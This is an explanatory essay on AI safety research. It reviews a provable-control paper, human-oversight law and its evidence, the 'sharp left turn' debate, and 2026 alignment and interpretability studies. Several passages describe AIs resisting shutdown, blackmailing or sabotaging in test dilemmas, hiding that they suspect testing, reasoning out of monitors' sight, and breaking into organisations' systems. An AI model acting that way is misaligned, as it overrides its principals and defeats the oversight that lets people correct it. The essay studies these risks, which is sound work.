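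*Governable AI: Provable Safety Under Extreme Threat Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence against an AI with infinite intelligence that wants to cause a catastrophe. The defence is a simple program that sits between the AI and whatever it controls, such as a car's brakes and steering. The program checks each command against a set of rules and blocks or corrects any command that breaks them. Digital signatures stop the AI from changing the program or the rules.

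The proof assumes that the AI and the machinery it controls run on separate devices, that the AI attacks only through software and networks, and that people can write rules that, if fully enforced, will keep critical systems from threatening society. Wang and colleagues put hardware attacks "outside the scope of this paper". They also leave out the question of whether the rules are complete, which they say "is not a technical issue".

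The formal proof states this last assumption as the claim that some set of rules turns every possible command into an acceptable one. It then shows that the device is running the signed program with the signed rules, and concludes that every command the device passes on is acceptable. The logic for signatures is standard, and the safety claim comes from the assumption.

One of the paper's example rules, that a car should slow down when it meets an obstacle, works only if something has already recognised the obstacle in the camera's pictures. The paper doesn't provide a way to do this, which is normally a job for AI. The rules also depend on the people who sign them. Wang and colleagues keep each signing key on a chip that a person carries, and consider theft of the key "completely blocked" if physical attacks are impossible. But an infinitely intelligent AI wouldn't need to steal the key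 if it could persuade its holder to sign a bad rule.

They tested the program with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which had to find its way across grid maps without leaving the road. On its own, the model succeeded 90% of the time on three-by-three maps and 10% of the time on seven-by-seven maps. When the program rejected illegal moves and made the model try again, it always succeeded. This shows that the program can enforce a complete rule, but a grid map is one of the few places where a complete rule is easy to write.

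This case meets all four conditions for offloading. Good rules are necessary, and writing them for a superintelligent AI is surely harder than checking signatures, which Wang and colleagues could do with existing tools. They expect regulators and legislators to write the rules. Traffic authorities do write them for cars, but nobody has agreed to do so for the existential risks in the paper's introduction. The abstract limits the claim to "the defined threat model", but a reader would hardly guess that this includes assuming people can write adequate rules. In the conclusion, Wang and colleagues drop even that condition and promise a mechanism "that AI must obey and humans can fully control".

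### Laws that require a human overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who receives welfare benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. When a system identifies somebody remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

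In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He concluded from earlier research that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they defer to bad advice and often make the decision worse when they overrule an algorithm. In his earlier experiments with Yiling Chen, people who saw an algorithm's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend made worse predictions than the algorithm alone, and couldn't tell how accurate they or the algorithm were. Green argued that such policies therefore do harm by making it look safe for governments to use flawed algorithms.

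A diligent overseer can easily add more errors than they correct. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong. An official reviews them all, catches 30% of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverses 3% of the right ones. That corrects 60 errors and adds 294, raising the total from 200 to 434. An official who catches 30% of the errors reduces the total only by reversing fewer than about 0.6% of the correct decisions, and that threshold falls as the system becomes more accurate.

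Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. These were averages for ordinary tasks, so a person might still catch a rare and terrible mistake. But the results suggest that oversight works worst when the AI is better at the task than the person overseeing it, which is increasingly when people need oversight.

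The debate experiments suggest one reason. Carro and colleagues' participants became no more accurate with a single AI adviser, but improved when a second AI argued the other side. An official who sees a system's recommendation and its explanation is in much the same position as the participants with one adviser. Article 14 doesn't require any such opposing argument, though a developer could provide one.

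There is still a good case for these duties. From 2015, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, with much less checking by staff than before, and unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. Staff with the time and authority to question the figures could have stopped many of those demands. A legal duty also gives people someone to complain to and forces developers to include a way to override or stop the system. But if the overseer has no real chance of catching mistakes, the duty may mainly supply someone to blame, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

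The EU's AI Act makes developers and the organisations that use their systems responsible for oversight, so the EU isn't offloading the problem. An organisation would be offloading it if it advertised "a human makes every final decision" as proof of safety without checking whether its overseers caught anything. Green wanted government agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then to get public approval.

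Such evidence needn't be hard to collect. Airport security agencies insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. An organisation could similarly mix 100 decisions it knows to be wrong and 100 it knows to be right into its overseers' normal work, and count how many of each they reverse. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a regulator could reasonably ask for those numbers, but it doesn't specify what numbers would be good enough.

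## The dispute over the hard parts of alignment

Planting known mistakes can show whether an overseer catches the errors a system makes today, but not how the system will behave once it is far more capable. Most plans for alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend, depend on that future behaviour. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reviewed more than a dozen such plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* and argued that most of them assume away the central difficulty. Several of the people he criticised replied in the comments.

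### The sharp left turn

Soares named this difficulty the "sharp left turn" in an earlier post. He expects some team to eventually build an AI whose abilities generalise, meaning they keep working in situations very unlike its training. Such an AI could master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world, but he predicts that its alignment won't generalise in the same way.

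His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it worked through hunger and sexual desire. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms rather than start eating and having sex for the sake of their descendants.

Soares also gives a reason to expect this of AI. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and getting things done, because they are useful for almost any goal. Nothing comparable draws a system towards the goal its developers intended. A capable system with nearly any goal also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, which works against any training to accept shutdown.

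He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in games and simulations. The AI learns to follow instructions, to let operators remove it from a game and to answer moral questions correctly, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities suddenly improve. Its reasoning skill carries over to new situations, but its willingness to be shut down does not.

Soares doesn't think the problem is extraordinarily hard. He compares it to mastering a scientific field, which people have done many times, and complains that hardly anyone is trying.

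### Truthful AI and eliciting latent knowledge

Soares also criticized a paper on truthful AI co-written by Owen Cotton-Barratt. As Soares presents the idea, developers could ask a truthful AI whether it was planning to deceive them, and how to fix it. He compares building such an AI with building one that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is just carbon atoms in a known arrangement, whereas truthfulness depends on what the operators understand and on which ways of translating an AI's concepts into human ones count as manipulation. Soares argues that nobody knows how to keep an AI aimed even at diamond through a sharp left turn, so a plan that starts with an AI that stays truthful assumes a solution to a harder version of the problem.

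Another target was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano then led. A model may contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. ARC wanted to train a second system, the reporter, to describe that knowledge.

Developers train most AI models by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's weights in many small steps. Christiano explained that his team usually considers a single step and asks how to get a reporter that is accurate after it, given one that was accurate before it. If they can always do this, then by induction an accurate reporter at the start of training leads to an accurate one at the end.

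Soares thinks this chain could break in two ways. An AI might gain abilities by some process other than gradient descent, much as people gained most of their technology through culture rather than genes. Its concepts might also change too fast for the reporter to follow. Scientists who had learned to read an animal's visual cortex would not know how to interpret its thoughts if the animal suddenly started doing topology. If the reporter did keep up, it would go through its own sharp left turn, and somebody would have to keep it truthful.

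Christiano replied that he had often considered other sources of ability and that some posed real problems, but he saw none that would defeat the approach. He read the objection about concepts as only a claim that ELK might fail, without an explanation of how. Another researcher on the project wrote that ELK was never intended to deal with the sharp left turn. It was meant to help people judge whether an AI's actions have good consequences, so that training rewards the right ones.

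Cotton-Barratt likewise answered that his paper wasn't trying to solve the hard part of alignment. He hoped that standards of truthfulness would leave society better able to handle hard problems, and that the work would attract people who weren't yet thinking about alignment. The paper has an appendix on alignment, and its main author agreed with him, quoting its warning that truthful AI would run into many of the same difficulties. The same passage does say that truthfulness "might provide a solution outright", so Soares had some basis for his reading. But the warning shows that the paper wasn't claiming to have removed the hard problems, and neither plan was offloading.

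### Attacking the problem or going round it

Soares distinguishes between plans that tackle the problem directly and plans that try to avoid it. He puts the work of John Wentworth, an independent researcher, in the first group. Wentworth suspects that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so that people who understood why could recognise those concepts even in an alien mind. Soares doubts this, but thinks it would solve a large part of the problem if it were true. Eric Drexler proposed dividing AI into narrow services, none of which would pursue goals of its own. Soares considers this an attempt to avoid the problem, and expects someone to build a more general system before the narrow ones have made the world safe.

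He is glad that some people are looking for ways to avoid the sharp left turn. A plan that succeeded wouldn't need to solve that problem, so it wouldn't be omitting anything necessary. The real objection to Drexler's plan is that it might not work, rather than that it ignores a problem it needs to solve.

Soares counts about three MIRI-supported approaches and one or two others that address the problem, and at least nine that assume it away or are meant to avoid it. He would be more hopeful if there were a hundred fairly independent attempts, even if he doubted each one. If each had a 2% chance of success, five independent attempts would have about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, and a hundred would have about an 87% chance.

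This is a good argument for spreading effort more widely, but Soares's count isn't an independent measure of where the effort goes. He acknowledges that MIRI funds, or has offered to fund, nearly every researcher doing new work that he thinks would help.

Soares also warned that the people in his imaginary dialogues weren't the real ones, and that he was probably misunderstanding their proposals in important ways. The warning was justified, since his imaginary Wentworth spends most of his time describing human values, and the real Wentworth replied that he had never spent much time on that. A commenter said they would be embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases instead of quotations. The essay is therefore much better evidence of what Soares thinks is missing than of what the others had proposed.

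### Who decides which part is hard

Christiano's broader reply was that researchers should identify the "hardest concrete difficulties" they can understand and work on those, even if they suspect that others will appear later. ARC writes down particular ways an AI's abilities might generalise, such as through an accurate model of cause and effect, longer chains of valid logic, or trial and error after release. It then asks whether a proposed alignment method would generalise too, and adds any case where it wouldn't to its list of problems. Christiano suspected that Soares was doing something similar less formally and had made a mistake, but couldn't tell, because Soares had shared only vague conclusions.

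Wentworth objected that this assumes stating the problem concretely isn't the hard part. If it is, people who work only on what they can already state will automatically fail. He thought work on the clear parts would help somewhat with the rest, but perhaps too slowly to ever succeed. When different plans keep failing because of similar obstacles, he wanted researchers to take the pattern seriously even before they could define it.

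Christiano answered that "concrete" means being able to give examples and point to where a particular plan breaks, not being formal. He agreed that a pattern of failures would be worth studying, but knew of no plan that had survived the ordinary objections and then failed because of a sharp left turn. In his view, existing plans fail for more basic reasons, such as an AI being able to manipulate the judge in a debate. He compared himself to a cryptographer who wants better key distribution to stop impostors from intercepting messages, and Soares to a sceptic who says the real difficulty is that security is hard.

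Wentworth called this a good reply and said he basically accepted it. But in another thread he argued that Christiano's approach leaves out a whole class of useful evidence.

The comparison with cryptography partly supports Christiano. Anyone can demonstrate the impostor's attack on Diffie and Hellman's key exchange with small numbers, and once Diffie and Hellman had described what a public file of keys must do, a student could work on the problem. But that attack was easy to state. Nobody in 2022 could produce a small-scale example of the sharp left turn for others to examine, which could be because it won't happen or because no AI was capable enough yet.

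Neither side can settle the dispute by appealing to authority. One commenter worried that alignment researchers' salaries and standing depend on believing that their work is useful. Soares has a similar interest in believing that the hard part is the part MIRI funds. It is fair to expect anyone who says a plan misses the hard part to describe a case in which the plan fails, in enough detail for its authors to check. Soares partly did this for ELK, but he argued mostly by analogy.

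### Whether the turn will come

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, agreed that the plans he favours barely address the sharp left turn. He leaves it out because he considers it unlikely, and works on the situations he expects instead. Richard Ngo, another researcher whose views Soares had described, shared Soares's worry but was less confident, giving Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%.

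Quintin Pope criticized the analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped the brain's systems for learning and reward, but a person's values come from what those systems learn during a lifetime, which Pope thinks is much more like training an AI. There are also billions of human lives to study, but only one case of evolution producing humans. He argued that someone who loves dogs is unlikely to wipe them out after gaining enormous power. Another commenter pointed out that upbringing can fail too, since a gay man raised among hostile people may hide his sexuality until he can leave.

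Pope's comparison seems closer to AI training than Soares's, because developers choose the training data and can correct problems they see, whereas natural selection had no foresight. But both analogies leave out the disputed change. After a sharp left turn, an AI might think quite differently from the one its developers trained, while a person who gains power still has a human brain.

Soares's view is also hard to test, though it could still be true. He said in advance that he wouldn't count some evidence, such as language models learning to answer moral questions. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that AI passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn might too, but he couldn't say which thresholds. He acknowledged that sceptics would probably remain sceptical until it was too late, and called this inconvenient.

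As with a safety test that a deceptive model might also pass, a good result should lower the estimated probability of a sharp left turn only if the result is more likely without one. If an encouraging result has a 90% chance of occurring without a turn and a 60% chance with one, it lowers Ngo's estimate from 20% to about 14%. If the result is equally likely either way, which is close to what Soares believes about most tests of present models, the estimate stays at 20%.

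### How far alignment training carries over

In the most informative recent experiments, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. The tests offered a model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime in order to reach its goal. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training:

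| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The last result is the most striking because the user faces the dilemma in those examples and the AI only gives advice, yet the training changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself. The model also did best overall on a separate, broader audit. Training on close copies of the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

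In another experiment, training on documents about how Claude should behave, combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that such documents can determine what models learn from later training. Two models with identical alignment training adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents. This supports part of Soares's argument, since examples of good behaviour alone didn't determine the models' values. The documents also give developers a way to influence those values that has no equivalent in natural selection.

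Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods carried over to tests the agents hadn't used and to models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better than the methods of 28 experienced researchers. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests can measure, and contrasted them with problems such as ELK, where people can't easily tell whether a solution works. Anthropic dropped "well-characterized" from the title of its announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). The omission is small, and Anthropic admits in the opening paragraph that measuring success in alignment is "enormously challenging", but the missing word distinguishes the failures that researchers can already measure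 from most of what Soares worries about.

Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. When its models broke into real organisations' systems in 2026, Anthropic partly blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the better results in May, because some methods generalise much further than others. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why theirs work.

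Poor generalisation is a problem for developers, but it doesn't closely match Soares's story either. In the story, everything at the imaginary company OpenMind looked fine until the AI's abilities suddenly increased, whereas failures at Anthropic have been visible and frequent enough for people to study them and train against them. A later, sudden failure remains possible, but developers have had more warning than OpenMind did.

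### Reading a model's mind in 2026

Soares said he would count interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as a real attempt at the hard parts of alignment if researchers aimed to understand an AI's mind well enough to redirect it. The field has since moved towards nearer-term goals. Neel Nanda, whom Soares also portrayed, is on the Google DeepMind team that announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of models and now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

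Anthropic made its change partly for an urgent reason. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor that writing may miss more. Still, by Soares's criteria, both teams have moved away from the work he most wanted.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a tool that resembles ELK's reporter. It pairs a system trained to describe a model's internal state in words with another trained to reconstruct that state from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so.

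This is real progress on reading information that a model doesn't state in its output. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth, and the two systems could in principle develop a code that misleads human readers, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. Such checks work as long as people have other methods that can follow the model's thinking, and Soares expects people to lose them.

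### What experiments can settle

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Soares had also criticised, now combines parts of both positions. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about future ones. Soares has not softened his position, and in September 2025 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligent AI whose title is its conclusion.

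Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, helps explain why researchers can agree about today's models and still disagree about the next ones. He distinguishes safe situations from dangerous ones, in which an AI that turned against people could succeed. Developers can test freely in safe situations, but they can't give a very capable AI a real chance to seize power just to see what it does. They eventually have to infer its behaviour in dangerous situations from its behaviour in safe ones. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out catastrophic actions by Claude Opus 4.5, and that nobody knows whether their methods will keep working as models improve.

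Experiments could test the disputed question more directly than they have so far. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But that training used exercises meant to make the model harmless, so it had the same aim as the documents. Soares's claim is about gains in ability that do nothing for alignment. A developer could align a small model, train it intensively on hacking or long projects alone, and measure how much of the alignment survives each increase in ability. If the alignment survived several large increases, Soares could still object that they were too small, but his prediction would look less likely. If the alignment broke down, Christiano would have a concrete example to work on.
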